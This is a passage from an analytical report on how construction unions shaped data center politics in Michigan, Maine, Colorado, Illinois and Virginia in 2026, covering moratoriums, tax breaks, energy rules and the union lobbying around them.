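Union members were already doing much of the work before the April 20 announcement. Walbridge reported more than 200,000 hours of union labor by May 5, and Oracle reported more than 300,000 by June 1. At that pace, workers would have put in about 55,000 hours between April 20 and May 5, and roughly 145,000 before the announcement. The parties may have agreed on terms before announcing them. Either way, the agreement gave the unions a guarantee covering every craft at a site that already used union labor. The guarantee came before most of the hiring, since only about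 700 of the promised 2,500 workers were on the site in June.

Walbridge also said it was setting up a training center on the site to support electrical apprentices. Whitmer promised that Michigan residents would be "first in line" for the jobs, which fits the usual practice of hiring through the local union hall.

In NABTU's announcement, Bruce Beal, president of the developer's parent company, Related Companies, called Michigan's union workforce "a huge factor" in the choice of the site. The workforce may have helped bring the project to Michigan, but it can't explain much about why the company chose Saline Township, since all four sites the company compared were in the state. In its lawsuit, the developer said the land's most important feature was probably the high-voltage lines crossing it, which had enough spare capacity for the project, according to Planet Detroit.

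### What the unions changed

By the time Whitaker testified in December, Related Digital had a court-approved settlement and was preparing the site. The reports of the September vote and the settlement don't mention the unions. The township allowed the campus on that land because it feared losing the lawsuit. This supports McManus's view that data centers would get built whether or not organized labor approved of them.

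The unions had more influence over who built the campus and on what terms, though Walbridge probably deserves part of the credit. It had worked with Michigan's building trades for a century and had been involved since the developer was comparing sites. Related Digital may have felt safe promising union jobs in October because it expected Walbridge to use union labor anyway.

The unions' effect on state politics is harder to judge. Whitmer, a Democrat, supported a project that most of its neighbors seemed to oppose, and the promise of union jobs made her position easier to defend. She might have supported it without that promise, since her office had approached OpenAI in the first place. But if Whitaker had objected at the hearing, it would have been awkward for Whitmer, and perhaps for the regulators.

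There is less sign that the unions bargained on behalf of the neighbors. At a groundbreaking ceremony on June 1, McGarvey said that working with the building trades meant "honest brokering with local communities". But the township's board and its lawyers had negotiated the $14 million the previous fall. The companies announced another $10 million at the ceremony, for a recreation center that serves the area, but Oracle (2026) doesn't attribute this to the unions.

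### Joliet and Hobart

Elsewhere, unions have made their case directly to the local officials considering a project. Levy describes a council meeting in Joliet, Illinois, where union members sat in the front row with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs". Alicia Morales, the resident who accused them of bullying, also told the council they had been disrespectful. This is one person's account, and Levy includes no reply from the union members.

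In Hobart, Indiana, the tension was between the union and the audience. Chuck Curry, the ironworkers' president, praised the council members as adults and said they understood taxes and business, which "most of the people here don't know".

Union support could well be useful to council members who want to approve an unpopular project. Levy says union representatives are sometimes the only people in a packed room who speak in favor. They give officials a local reason to vote yes, which a technology company's lawyer can't easily do. But insulting or intimidating residents could also harden the opposition, and Levy doesn't say whether the unions changed any votes in either city. Their presence probably matters most where a council has a real choice, and in Saline Township the lawyers had persuaded most of the board that it didn't have one.

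### How other Michigan towns reacted

Many Michigan communities responded to the Saline case by trying to stop similar projects. At least 19 municipalities had adopted moratoriums by early February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $16 billion Stargate AI data center was built*. The neighboring City of Saline had imposed a 12-month ban in January. Washtenaw County's commissioners later passed a resolution supporting local moratoriums, and in April the water authority in nearby Ypsilanti stopped approving service to data centers for a year. Legislators from both parties proposed a one-year pause for the whole state, but Whitmer and the speaker of the Michigan House opposed it.

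Fred Lucas, another of Saline Township's attorneys, said other communities might be better able to push back. A town that already has industrial land can more easily argue that a data center belongs there instead of on a farm. A moratorium could give a town without such land time to choose a place for industry before a developer does. Lucas thought the Stargate campus would itself help protect Saline Township against further claims of exclusionary zoning.

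Officials in Augusta Township, also in Washtenaw County, approved a rezoning for a $1 billion data center. Opponents collected 957 signatures to force a public vote, and in August 2026 voters rejected the rezoning. Saline Township residents got no referendum, even though their board had voted against the project there. The Augusta opponents' victory may not be final. *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026) reported on December 4 that another developer was looking at the township.

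That developer is already working on a one-gigawatt campus for Google in Van Buren Township, near the Detroit airport. The planning commission there approved the site plan in October. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) called this approval the last major permitting hurdle. So the moratoriums have made it harder to build data centers in Michigan, but not impossible.

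### The tax break and the present state of the project

The settlement with Saline Township also required the board to approve a 50 percent tax break for 12 years. The parties had agreed to this when they valued the project at $4.8 billion. By July 2026 the valuation had risen to $43 billion, which would make the tax break worth $147 million a year. On July 14 the board tried to limit the break by approving it only for the original $4.8 billion, which would have reduced it to less than $20 million a year, according to *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026).

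The limit lasted three days. After Landry advised that it would violate the consent judgment, the board voted unanimously before a mostly hostile crowd to grant the full tax break, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). At the higher valuation, one year of the break is worth more than ten times the $14 million in community benefits. Oracle points out that the project will still pay well over $150 million a year in tax on average, with almost half of the benefit going to the township.

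Nessel has continued to challenge the power contracts, appealing in April and filing a brief in August. Environmental groups have also asked the Michigan Court of Appeals to overturn the approval. The groups argued that it exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs (Davidson, 2026).

The site also became an issue in the governor's race. The Republican candidate, John James, spoke outside it on October 2, according to *Governor’s race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project* (Jackson, 2026). The husband of his Democratic opponent, Jocelyn Benson, is a vice president at Related Companies and had said he would stay out of any projects before the state if she won.

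None of this appears to have stopped construction. In June, all the campus buildings were under construction, and the first of the three data halls was nearly complete. DTE's application had given an opening date of December 2026, with full power a year later. At the groundbreaking, the companies expected the first part to start operating in early 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example* (2026).

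## Maine: the vetoed statewide moratorium

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. The building trades wanted the veto, but Mills's reasons were different from theirs. She thought a moratorium was appropriate but objected that this one would stop a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. According to AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026), legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed moratoriums, but no other state's bill had passed even one chamber. New York's legislature passed one in June, as French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*.

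### From a study to a ban

Melanie Sachs, a Democratic state representative, sponsored the bill, LD 307, which began as a proposal for a study. When she presented it to the energy committee on February 5, it would only have set up a council on AI data centers (*Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307*, 2026).

Unions supported that version. In *Maine Labor Climate Council testimony in support of LD 307*, Cuddy spoke for a coalition of 16 public- and private-sector unions. He said that data centers could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, but that people elsewhere blamed them for higher electricity prices and enormous water use. He said a study could help Maine get the jobs and avoid some of the harm. He also asked the committee to remember, once the council reported back, that people who make their living "running conduit, pouring concrete, and hanging steel" need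 things to build.

In early March the committee added a moratorium. Maine House Democrats said the amended bill would bar towns and state agencies until November 1, 2027, from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more. A 13-member council would report by February 1, 2027, leaving the next legislature nine months to write rules before the pause ended.

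Twenty megawatts is a low threshold by national standards; the Stargate campus in Michigan will need up to 70 times as much. Maine's projects are small, but the limit would still have affected several of them. At the former Loring Air Force Base, a developer had arranged for a total of 26 megawatts, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. A $300 million proposal in Sanford was also at risk.

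Plautz reported that unions withdrew their support after the committee added the ban. Shedlock, the president of the Maine Building and Construction Trades Council, said the bill had become a "partisan litmus test" for Democrats who wanted to show they opposed data centers. This change was consistent with Cuddy's testimony. A study might have led to rules that let members build data centers, while a ban would stop the work before anyone had written the rules.

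### Are construction jobs worth less because they end?

Shedlock was especially troubled to hear legislators dismiss data center work as "temporary jobs", and answered that all construction work is temporary. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the jobs aren't real, but it is a less convincing reason for a town to accept a data center, because residents also have to consider what they'll have once the crew leaves. Unlike a school, which goes on to teach children, a data center leaves mainly tax revenue and a small permanent staff, which at Jay meant at least 100 people, or about one for every $5.5 million invested.

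The moratorium would also have harmed construction workers less than a permanent ban. It allowed smaller data centers and every other kind of building, and it would have expired in 2027. Some of the work might never have come even without the moratorium, since local opposition had already ended proposals in Lewiston and Wiscasset. Still, a worker with no job lined up can't wait a year for the next project, and a developer who has to wait may give up. Shedlock acknowledged that the labor movement "has some work to do" before more legislators share his view of construction employment.

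### The paper mill in Jay

The Androscoggin Mill had supported generations of families in and around Jay. A boiler exploded there in 2020, and the mill closed in 2023. It then made up about 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Maine Governor's Office.

The site's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, wanted to turn the mill into a $550 million data center. The Bangor Daily News (2026) reported in March that JGT2 had an agreement with a national company, Sentinel Data Centers, to occupy a million square feet on two floors. Tony McDonald, a JGT2 principal, told the town's select board that month that "the moratorium would kill this project", according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*.

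Republicans on the energy committee proposed a version of the bill that would let the state's utility regulator exempt a project already underway if it wouldn't materially raise customers' costs. The law firm Preti Flaherty, which represented the Jay and Sanford developers, ran social media ads for this version in 28 House districts. O'Connor's *Maine lawmakers targeted by social media campaign opposing data center ban* found that 24 of the targeted representatives were Democrats. One of them, Walter Runte, called the campaign "a pseudo advocacy group" created to benefit two clients.

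The House rejected an attempt to exempt Jay from the moratorium, 115 to 29. Democrats had only a slim majority, so many Republicans must have voted against the exemption too, perhaps because they wanted no moratorium at all. The bill then passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13.

Some Republicans argued, much as McManus did, that data centers would get built anyway. In *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026), Senator Matt Harrington predicted that developers would go to states that burn more coal, and that Maine would receive the pollution. Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat, said worried residents would keep stopping projects town by town until the state had proper regulations.

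### The veto and the failed override

Mills had publicly asked for the exemption before the bill reached her. According to NHPR's *Maine Legislature passes first in the nation ban on data centers* (2026), she told reporters, "The people of Jay need those jobs," but made her support conditional on guardrails for water and electricity.

Mills repeated the point in her April 24 veto letter, released by the Maine Governor's Office. She called a moratorium "appropriate" because of the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states. But she wrote that the Jay project would bring substantial property tax revenue and more than 800 construction jobs, in addition to the permanent jobs. It would also reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical infrastructure, which she said would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. She wrote that she would have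 signed the bill if it had included the exemption.

Sachs, whose father had worked at the mill, disputed much of this during the override debate (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). She said some of the "several permits" Mills had mentioned were for an earlier project that wasn't a data center. She and her colleagues had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy, but hadn't received it.

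Mills and Sachs also disagreed about the town's role. Mills wrote that Jay had worked on the data center project for two years, but Sachs said town officials had learned of it only after she introduced her bill. Both accounts could be partly true if the town had spent that time trying to redevelop the mill without knowing who would move in.

On April 29 the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the 92 votes needed, with 13 members not voting, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). An override required two-thirds in both chambers, so the House vote alone killed the bill. Kail, in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*, also reports that the Senate voted 20 to 11 to sustain the veto, which is hard to reconcile with the Senate's 21 to 13 vote for the bill earlier in the month.

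Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, also made the national security argument during the House debate, saying that "our enemies are not going to stop putting data centers in their countries".

### How much credit the unions deserve

In her letter, Mills said the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to her in support of the Jay project. She added "among others", which could include unions, but she didn't name any or say whether union members would get the construction jobs.

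The compromise Mills wanted is better evidence that the veto depended little on the unions. If legislators had exempted Jay, she would have signed a moratorium that the building trades opposed, and it would have covered Sanford and other large projects. The unions avoided a moratorium because the legislature refused to exempt Jay, not because they had persuaded the governor that moratoriums were wrong.

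The developer may have had more to do with the veto. For *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, O'Connor (2026) obtained emails showing that the developer had solicited local letters of support to help Mills justify it. Mills could point to support from town and county officials, whereas in Joliet and Hobart it was union members who had given officials a local reason to say yes. The Maine officials already knew that Jay had lost a large taxpayer, so their support was probably sincere even if the developer had asked for the letters.

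Union pressure might have mattered more in the legislature. To override the veto, supporters would have had to win over 20 of the 65 members who voted no. But before the vote, the Bangor Daily News expected Republicans and a small number of Democrats to supply the votes Mills needed to sustain it. The unions may have helped persuade a few of those Democrats, though they had been unable to stop the bill from passing earlier, when it needed only a simple majority.

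The IBEW's New England district praised the veto, saying that Maine could protect ratepayers and natural resources without a ban. This shows that the unions supported the veto, but not that they brought it about.

### An awkward issue in the Senate primary

Mills was also running for the US Senate, and she was far behind Graham Platner, an oyster farmer and military veteran, in polls for the Democratic nomination. She vetoed the moratorium, which was popular among Democrats, six weeks before the June 9 primary. Ryan Fecteau, the speaker of the Maine House, supported her campaign but called the veto a "disastrous decision". Valli Geiger, a state representative who supported Platner, called it "a final act of betrayal".

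Platner himself did not criticize it. The state's building trades council opposed the moratorium and, according to the Bangor Daily News, had been important to his political rise. In the week of the veto, he appeared at NABTU's legislative conference, where Microsoft and the federation announced their agreement.

Platner's position differed somewhat from the unions'. Before the veto, he had told NBC News that Mills should sign the bill, although he called it a "Band-Aid" and wanted federal AI standards that protected workers. When reporters asked about the veto, his spokesperson referred them to that interview. Platner says that corporations always use new technology against people, so he might have been expected to attack Mills for siding with a data center developer. His ties to the building trades are a plausible reason for his restraint, but he was also well ahead and had less need to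 attack her.

The veto is equally hard to explain as a reward for union support, because the building trades were helping Mills's opponent when she took the side they preferred. She may have hoped to win over some of their members, but her demand for the Jay exemption fits her stated concern for the town, which is in the county where she had long lived.

### No state tax breaks

The day before the veto, Mills signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from two state business incentive programs. One exempts business equipment from property tax. The other, the Dirigo program, is closed to data centers that begin operations on or after August 1, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature, so the Jay project would not qualify for it.

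Grohoski, who sponsored the law, argued that the programs were meant for businesses that create long-term, good-paying jobs, according to Maine Senate Democrats' *Sen. Grohoski champions new Maine law excluding data centers* (2026). Shedlock's point about temporary work doesn't really answer her. A construction job may be as good as any other for the person doing it, but a state that gives up tax revenue every year has reason to ask how many of the jobs will last as long as the tax breaks. The law also ordered a study, due in November, of possible incentives for data centers, according to Stateside's *2026 Maine Legislative Session Wrap Up*, so the state hadn't ruled them out for good.

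### The Jay project after the veto

McDonald had expected to hand over the building by the end of 2026 and see the data center open in early 2028. Mills had vetoed the statewide moratorium to save the project, but seven weeks later it was on hold. Sentinel had reportedly said it did not intend to go forward, according to *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says* (LaFlamme, 2026).

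JGT2 revived the plan on November 9 with new permit applications (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). By then Maine had elected as governor Hannah Pingree, a Democrat who had promised during the campaign to advance a moratorium on her first day in office. On November 10, she said Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). JGT2 planned to answer residents' questions at an open house on December 10 (The Maine Monitor, *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*).

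O'Connor (2026) reported in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* that voters in eight other Maine towns had just approved bans, including a permanent one in North Berwick. Grohoski has also resubmitted the moratorium from LD 307, with the same end date of November 1, 2027. Butts (2026) explains in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* that the new version leaves out the council because Mills created one by executive order, whose final report is due by January 29.

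The moratorium may have little effect even under a sympathetic governor. Grohoski's bill can take effect immediately only if two-thirds of each chamber support it. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after the session ends, a date Sachs had earlier estimated would be around October 2027, according to the Sun Journal. The pause would then last about a month. Opponents, including the building trades, can therefore make the bill nearly useless if just over a third of the members of either chamber side with them.

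A second bill, from Senator-elect Sophie Warren, may give the unions more to bargain over. It would draw on the council's recommendations to protect ratepayers, water and land, and would require data centers to create "good-paying jobs".

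## Colorado, Illinois and Virginia: energy rules and tax breaks

In Maine, the unions opposed a ban but could point to their support for a study. In 2026, Democratic politicians in Colorado, Illinois and Virginia proposed milder measures that would have let companies keep building data centers, but under stricter rules on power or without a tax break. Construction unions opposed these measures too, arguing in all three states that companies would take the projects and the jobs elsewhere.

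### Colorado's clean power bill

State Senator Cathy Kipp introduced Senate Bill 102 in February. It applied to new data centers with a peak load above 30 megawatts (BillSponsor, *Colorado Senate Bill 102*, 2026), a slightly higher threshold than Maine's. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that companies would have had to pay the full cost of their power, hold public hearings and sign benefit agreements with their neighbors. The bill was also meant to keep data centers from pushing the state past its greenhouse gas emissions limits. By May it included a requirement to match electricity use with renewable energy, according to Cole's *Colorado killed its only data center water bills*.

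The bill the unions opposed already included labor standards for data center operators when Kipp introduced it, according to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026). But it had no tax break. Colorado has no sales tax exemption for data centers, and a rival bill from Representative Alex Valdez offered one lasting 20 to 30 years. A company would have qualified by investing $250 million within five years and creating some jobs that paid at least 110 percent of the average local wage.

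The Colorado Sun reported in early May that Kipp had been negotiating with labor groups. Over the last weekend of the session, she added a tax break of her own. Companies would have competed for two 15-year exemptions a year, and the state would have judged them on clean energy, water efficiency, job quality and other criteria.

The unions stayed opposed. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," Kipp told Plautz. On May 11, two days before the legislature adjourned, the committee voted nine to zero to postpone her bill indefinitely, at her request. Valdez's bill had died in committee four days earlier.

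Kipp's frustration is understandable, but her tax break was worth much less to developers than Valdez's. A company that met all of her bill's conditions could still lose the competition for the exemption, while his bill guaranteed it to any company that qualified. The unions wanted developers to choose Colorado, and a developer comparing states would probably have given little weight to a benefit it might not get.

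### Would the projects have gone to Wyoming?

One opponent of Kipp's bill was Climate Jobs Colorado, a labor coalition that favors climate policy and includes the AFL-CIO and the Laborers. It argued that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state to build in. Its executive director, Nate Bernstein, told Plautz that construction could move to neighboring states like Wyoming, where data centers might burn fossil fuels.

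A clean power rule can help construction unions by creating work on wind farms and transmission lines. But if the rule drives away the data center that would have bought the power, union members lose the work of building both the data center and the wind farm, and the emissions occur in another state.

There is decent evidence that tax breaks affect where the biggest data centers go. Howard Geller, an energy efficiency advocate who helped negotiate the Colorado legislation, said that more than 30 other states offer incentives and that developers of the largest centers tend to build where they are offered (Booth, 2026, *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*). Geller wants stricter regulation, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Supporters of data centers, including unions, said that Wyoming and Utah were already recruiting Colorado workers to build them (TSS Colorado,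 *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards*).

Kipp's rules had never taken effect, so they can't have been the reason if projects were already going to Wyoming and Utah. Colorado had about 60 small and medium data centers and few giant ones when it offered no tax break and had no special environmental rules for the industry. This supports the unions' demand for an incentive, but it is much weaker evidence that clean power requirements would have driven away projects Colorado could otherwise have won.

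Rules on power supply can also matter. Hurlbut (2026), an economist who helped set up Texas's system of electricity choice, draws on that experience in *A Smarter Way to Bring Data Centers to Colorado*. Texas's tax breaks will cost the state an estimated $1.3 billion this year, but Texas also lets data centers negotiate their own electricity supply. Hurlbut argues that they would be better off there than in other states even without the tax breaks. If he is right, a state can attract data centers without a large subsidy, but it can also deter them by making power expensive or hard to get.

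Some projects will probably stay in Colorado regardless. CoreSite is building a data center in north Denver that will eventually draw 65 to 75 megawatts, although the state offers no sales tax exemption. A company that wants to be near customers in Denver can't easily serve them from a remote site in Wyoming, while a company training AI models has more freedom to choose its location.

Bernstein also assumed that Colorado would be easier to build in without the bill. One week after the bill failed, Denver's city council unanimously passed a one-year moratorium, and Jefferson County adopted its own the next day. Booth attributes the local pauses partly to the legislature's failure to act. By the end of November, at least 18 municipalities had imposed pauses, according to Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). Some might have done so even if Kipp's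 bill had passed. Still, a developer who could have accepted her rules may now be unable to build in Denver.

### Why labor's support might not have saved the bill

Kipp told Plautz that the bill "was never going to get through without labor support". As a sponsor, she was well placed to know this, but she may have preferred to blame the unions rather than admit that she lacked votes for other reasons.

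The bill had many other opponents. According to Cole, Vantage Data Centers registered five lobbyists against it on the first day of the session. Tract, which acquires land for data centers, spent $169,500 on lobbying, and the data center company Crusoe spent $125,000. An electric cooperative and a Teamsters local registered their opposition on the day of the final vote. The industry argued that the energy and water rules would scare away development, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry* (2026). Legislators also had only a few days to consider the rewritten bill.

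Kipp needed to add the tax break to win over labor, but many supporters of regulation rejected it. Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the committee, said that people were "overwhelmingly against any kind of incentives", according to Big Pivots' *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?*. In July, Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate's *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026) called for a statewide moratorium and no state or local tax incentives under current conditions.

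Kipp has already filed her bill for the 2027 session. Slevin (2026) reported in *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* that legislators expect to consider proposals ranging from a moratorium to tax incentives when they return in January. Governor-elect Phil Weiser has promised to sign regulation. Bernstein said his coalition was eager to negotiate, but the unions may face a tougher bill than the one they helped stop.

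### Illinois: the POWER Act and the governor's pause

Illinois Democrats made two proposals. The first, the POWER Act (Protecting Our Water, Energy and Ratepayers), would have prevented data centers from shifting their costs to other customers and required them to power their own operations, according to Beecher Local's *Questions loom after data center legislation stalls* (2026). It also would have barred them from signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Levy lists the requirement that data centers supply their own energy among the proposals that unions worked against.

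The second came from Governor JB Pritzker, who asked the legislature in his February budget address to stop authorizing new tax break agreements for two years while the state studied how data centers affect electricity and water. Projects that already had agreements would have kept them, according to the University of Illinois' *Data center growth in Illinois spurs debate over energy reliability and affordability*.

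To qualify for the Illinois program, which Pritzker signed into law in 2019, a data center must involve an investment of at least $250 million over five years and create at least 20 well-paid jobs. Its owner is then exempt from several state and local taxes, according to ENR. The breaks were worth more than $983 million to 27 data centers from 2020 to 2024, according to a state report cited in Illinois Environmental Council's *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*. That is an average of about $36 million per data center over the period, and a total of nearly $200 million a year.

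Operating Engineers Local 150, which has members in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa, opposed the pause. "Like any other industry, we want to build all these things," its executive director, Marc Poulos, told Plautz. A tax break matters to his members only if it brings construction, and a company that can't get one for two years might build elsewhere. Some members could follow the work to Indiana, but those who live in Illinois would rather not have to.

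The legislature passed neither proposal before its spring session ended. E&E News' *Pritzker hits pause on Illinois data center subsidies* reports that the growing divide with labor "helped doom" the tax pause. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch said more generally that he wanted to be sure the Democratic caucus was in a good place. These accounts are compatible, since Democrats who depend on both unions and environmental groups had a good reason to avoid a vote that would anger one of them.

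Business groups opposed the pause too, and argued that the threat of lawsuits under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act could send companies to Indiana or Wisconsin. The act lets people sue companies that collect facial scans, voiceprints and similar data without permission. Meta paid $650 million to settle one such case over Facebook's facial recognition. In response to the business groups' concerns, the budget talks also touched on changes to the act.

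This makes it hard to tell how much the unions contributed to the pause's failure. Plautz attributes the privacy complaint to business groups and the defense of construction work to labor. A legislator could have agreed with the unions about tax breaks and still wanted to keep the privacy law, or the reverse. Legislators took up the budget an hour before their midnight deadline, and by then they may have left out anything that still lacked an agreement.

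### Pritzker acts alone

Five days later, on June 5, Pritzker ordered the state's commerce department to stop processing new tax break agreements from July 1. NBC News noted that the governor can't end the program by himself. He could, however, delay new agreements, and his announcement gave no end date for the pause. The IBEW responded that "no governor is a king" (Miller, 2026, *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*).

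Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, asked Pritzker to reverse the order. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the group predicted that the investment would go to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, "where those data centers will be built anyway, just without Illinois workers". It added that these states are on the same electrical grid, so the pause wouldn't lower anyone's bills.

The point about the grid is a good one, because PJM, the regional grid, serves 67 million people in 13 states, including part of Illinois. A data center in Ohio can therefore raise the price of power in Chicago. By Pritzker's own figures, demand from data centers had already raised costs across PJM by $13 billion. If a project moves across the state line, Illinois customers may still pay more for electricity, and Illinois workers lose the jobs. But the state keeps its tax revenue and its water, which also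 concerned Pritzker.

It is less clear how many projects would move. Ohio, one of the three states the unions named, was also pausing its tax credits, so a developer wouldn't necessarily find a better offer there. Illinois had approved 27 data centers for its program by the end of 2024, while many market estimates put the total operating in the state above 200, so most apparently opened without this tax break. But the 27 are probably among the largest, and large projects provide most of the construction work.

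Pritzker expected the legislature to take up the POWER Act in the autumn veto session, held on November 17–19 and December 1–3 (Miller 2026, *Coverage roundup*). He wanted data centers to pay for new energy, preferably clean, and install closed-loop water systems. In October he acknowledged that disagreement remained but said he expected a bill to be ready (Talamonti 2026, *Disagreement remains over data center legislation*).

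Dougherty (2026) reports in *Data center inaction* that the negotiations broke down during the session, although the parties planned to keep talking. Senator Ram Villivalam, a sponsor of the POWER Act, was also sponsoring another bill that environmental advocates had dismissed as "skinny" (Dougherty, 2026). According to Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, the last chance to pass the POWER Act is a January session, before the newly elected legislators take their seats.

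Pritzker's order gave the unions more reason to accept a compromise, provided it would bring the tax breaks back. In the spring, the unions benefited when the legislature did nothing, because the tax breaks continued and data centers faced no new energy rules. Since July, inaction has still meant no new energy rules, but it has also left new projects without state tax breaks.

### Virginia: what the exemption costs

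Virginia has the most data centers of the three states and by far the most expensive tax break. Companies that invest $150 million and create 50 jobs pay no sales tax on computer equipment, according to SEJ's *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The exemption dates from 2010 and also covers software and leased equipment. It is due to expire in 2035, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026).

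SEJ puts the value of the exemption at $1.9 billion in 2025, while WHRO (2026) puts it at $1.6 billion for fiscal 2026. The lower figure may leave out local governments' share of the tax. By either figure, the exemption costs at least eight times as much per year as the Illinois program did. At a tax rate of 5.3 percent, $1.9 billion in forgone tax implies that companies bought roughly $36 billion of equipment and software. The cost rises with every server they install, and AI servers are expensive.

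In February, Virginia Senate Democrats led by Louise Lucas proposed a budget that would end the state's data center tax exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. They wanted the money for public services, and teachers joined a news conference in support, according to WTVR's *Virginia debates data center tax exemption* (2026). House Democrats wanted to keep the exemption but add clean energy requirements.

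### Jason Parker's case

Electricians, plumbers and pipefitters rallied at the state Capitol on February 26 to defend the exemption, WTVR's *Unions rally to save Virginia data center tax exemption* (2026) reported. Jason Parker, president of the Virginia State Building and Construction Trades Council and vice president of an IBEW local, was one of the unions' main spokespeople. He told Plautz that the boom in Northern Virginia had brought some of the best opportunities for union workers since the 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement led manufacturers to move work abroad. If legislators gave in to public pressure, he asked, "what can we build? What industry are we allowed to have?"

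IBEW members told legislators that data centers had helped many of them earn significantly higher wages. They feared that the companies would leave for the dozens of states with similar tax breaks, according to Henrico Citizen's *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption*. Parker said that the industry's presence in Virginia meant that "we ain't got to pack our bags and go travel".

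To support this argument, the industry could cite an estimate by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research agency, that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But the Senate's budget staff expected the state to gain about $1 billion if the exemption ended. If 90 percent of the companies' purchases disappeared, the tax would bring in less than $200 million a year. So the staff must have assumed that most companies would keep buying equipment in Virginia and pay the tax.

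The two estimates cover slightly different questions. JLARC's is about what brought the investment to Virginia, while the Senate had to consider what companies already there would do next. Those companies can't move finished buildings and still need to replace old servers, but they can much more easily put their next campus in another state, and construction workers depend on that next campus. Parker could therefore be right to worry about his members even if the state would come out ahead financially.

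### A compromise after months of deadlock

The exemption became the main obstacle to a state budget. *Virginia House and Senate clash over data center tax breaks* (Janney, 2026) reported that talks were at a standstill on March 13, a day before the regular session was due to end. House delegates and business groups warned that ending the exemption could hurt investment and the state's reputation with companies.

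On June 16, two weeks before the budget deadline, the Virginia Senate conceded and proposed keeping the sales tax exemption for data centers. Its new proposal added a tax on their diesel generators that Senate leaders said would raise $1.8 billion, according to WYDaily's *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) described the tax as an "impact fee" meant to break the stalemate.

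The budget legislators passed on June 22 taxed electricity instead. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) called the tax unprecedented. Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who had promised to sign a budget by June 30, praised the compromise and took credit for helping shape it, according to Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026).

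Parker's side kept the exemption, but not the low costs that he said would keep companies in Virginia. A data center owner there can still buy servers without paying sales tax but now faces a tax on the power to run them. If developers are as sensitive to costs as the unions say, some new projects should go elsewhere. If companies instead keep building in Virginia at about the same rate, unions in other states will find it harder to argue that a new charge would drive developers away.

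### How much the unions decided

SMACNA's *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026) credits labor with influencing or helping defeat restrictions in Illinois and Colorado, among other states. SMACNA represents sheet metal contractors, who also profit from data center projects, and its short notice adds no evidence of its own. Kipp's account is more persuasive because she had tried and failed to win over the unions. It shows that she needed their support, but not that their support would have been enough.

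The unions probably had the most influence inside the Democratic Party. As at town council meetings, they could give politicians a reason to side with the industry that the companies' lobbyists couldn't give. The party was already divided in all three states, and sponsors needed nearly everyone's agreement to act before a deadline.

The unions had less success getting bills passed than blocking them, which is easier. In Colorado they wanted a tax break that developers could rely on, but the state still has none. In Illinois they helped protect the tax breaks in the legislature, but the governor then suspended new ones. Their clearest success was in Virginia, where they were defending an existing law and had the House leadership and business groups on their side. The House might well have held out without the unions, since it had its own reasons to worry about investment.

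## Pennsylvania and New Jersey: labor conditions in data center rules

Unions in Colorado and Illinois spent much of 2026 opposing bills. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, unions also got their own terms into data center rules, mainly on wages and apprenticeships. National union leaders endorsed strict energy requirements in Pennsylvania, although labor groups had fought a clean power bill in Colorado a few months earlier.

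### Amazon's plan and the GRID standards

In June 2025 Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, announced that Amazon would spend $20 billion on two data center projects in eastern Pennsylvania. Levy reported for the Associated Press that Rob Bair of the state building trades council stood with Shapiro and the company's executives. Shapiro's office expected 1,250 permanent jobs, or one for every $16 million invested, so Bair's members probably had more to gain from construction than from the finished data centers.

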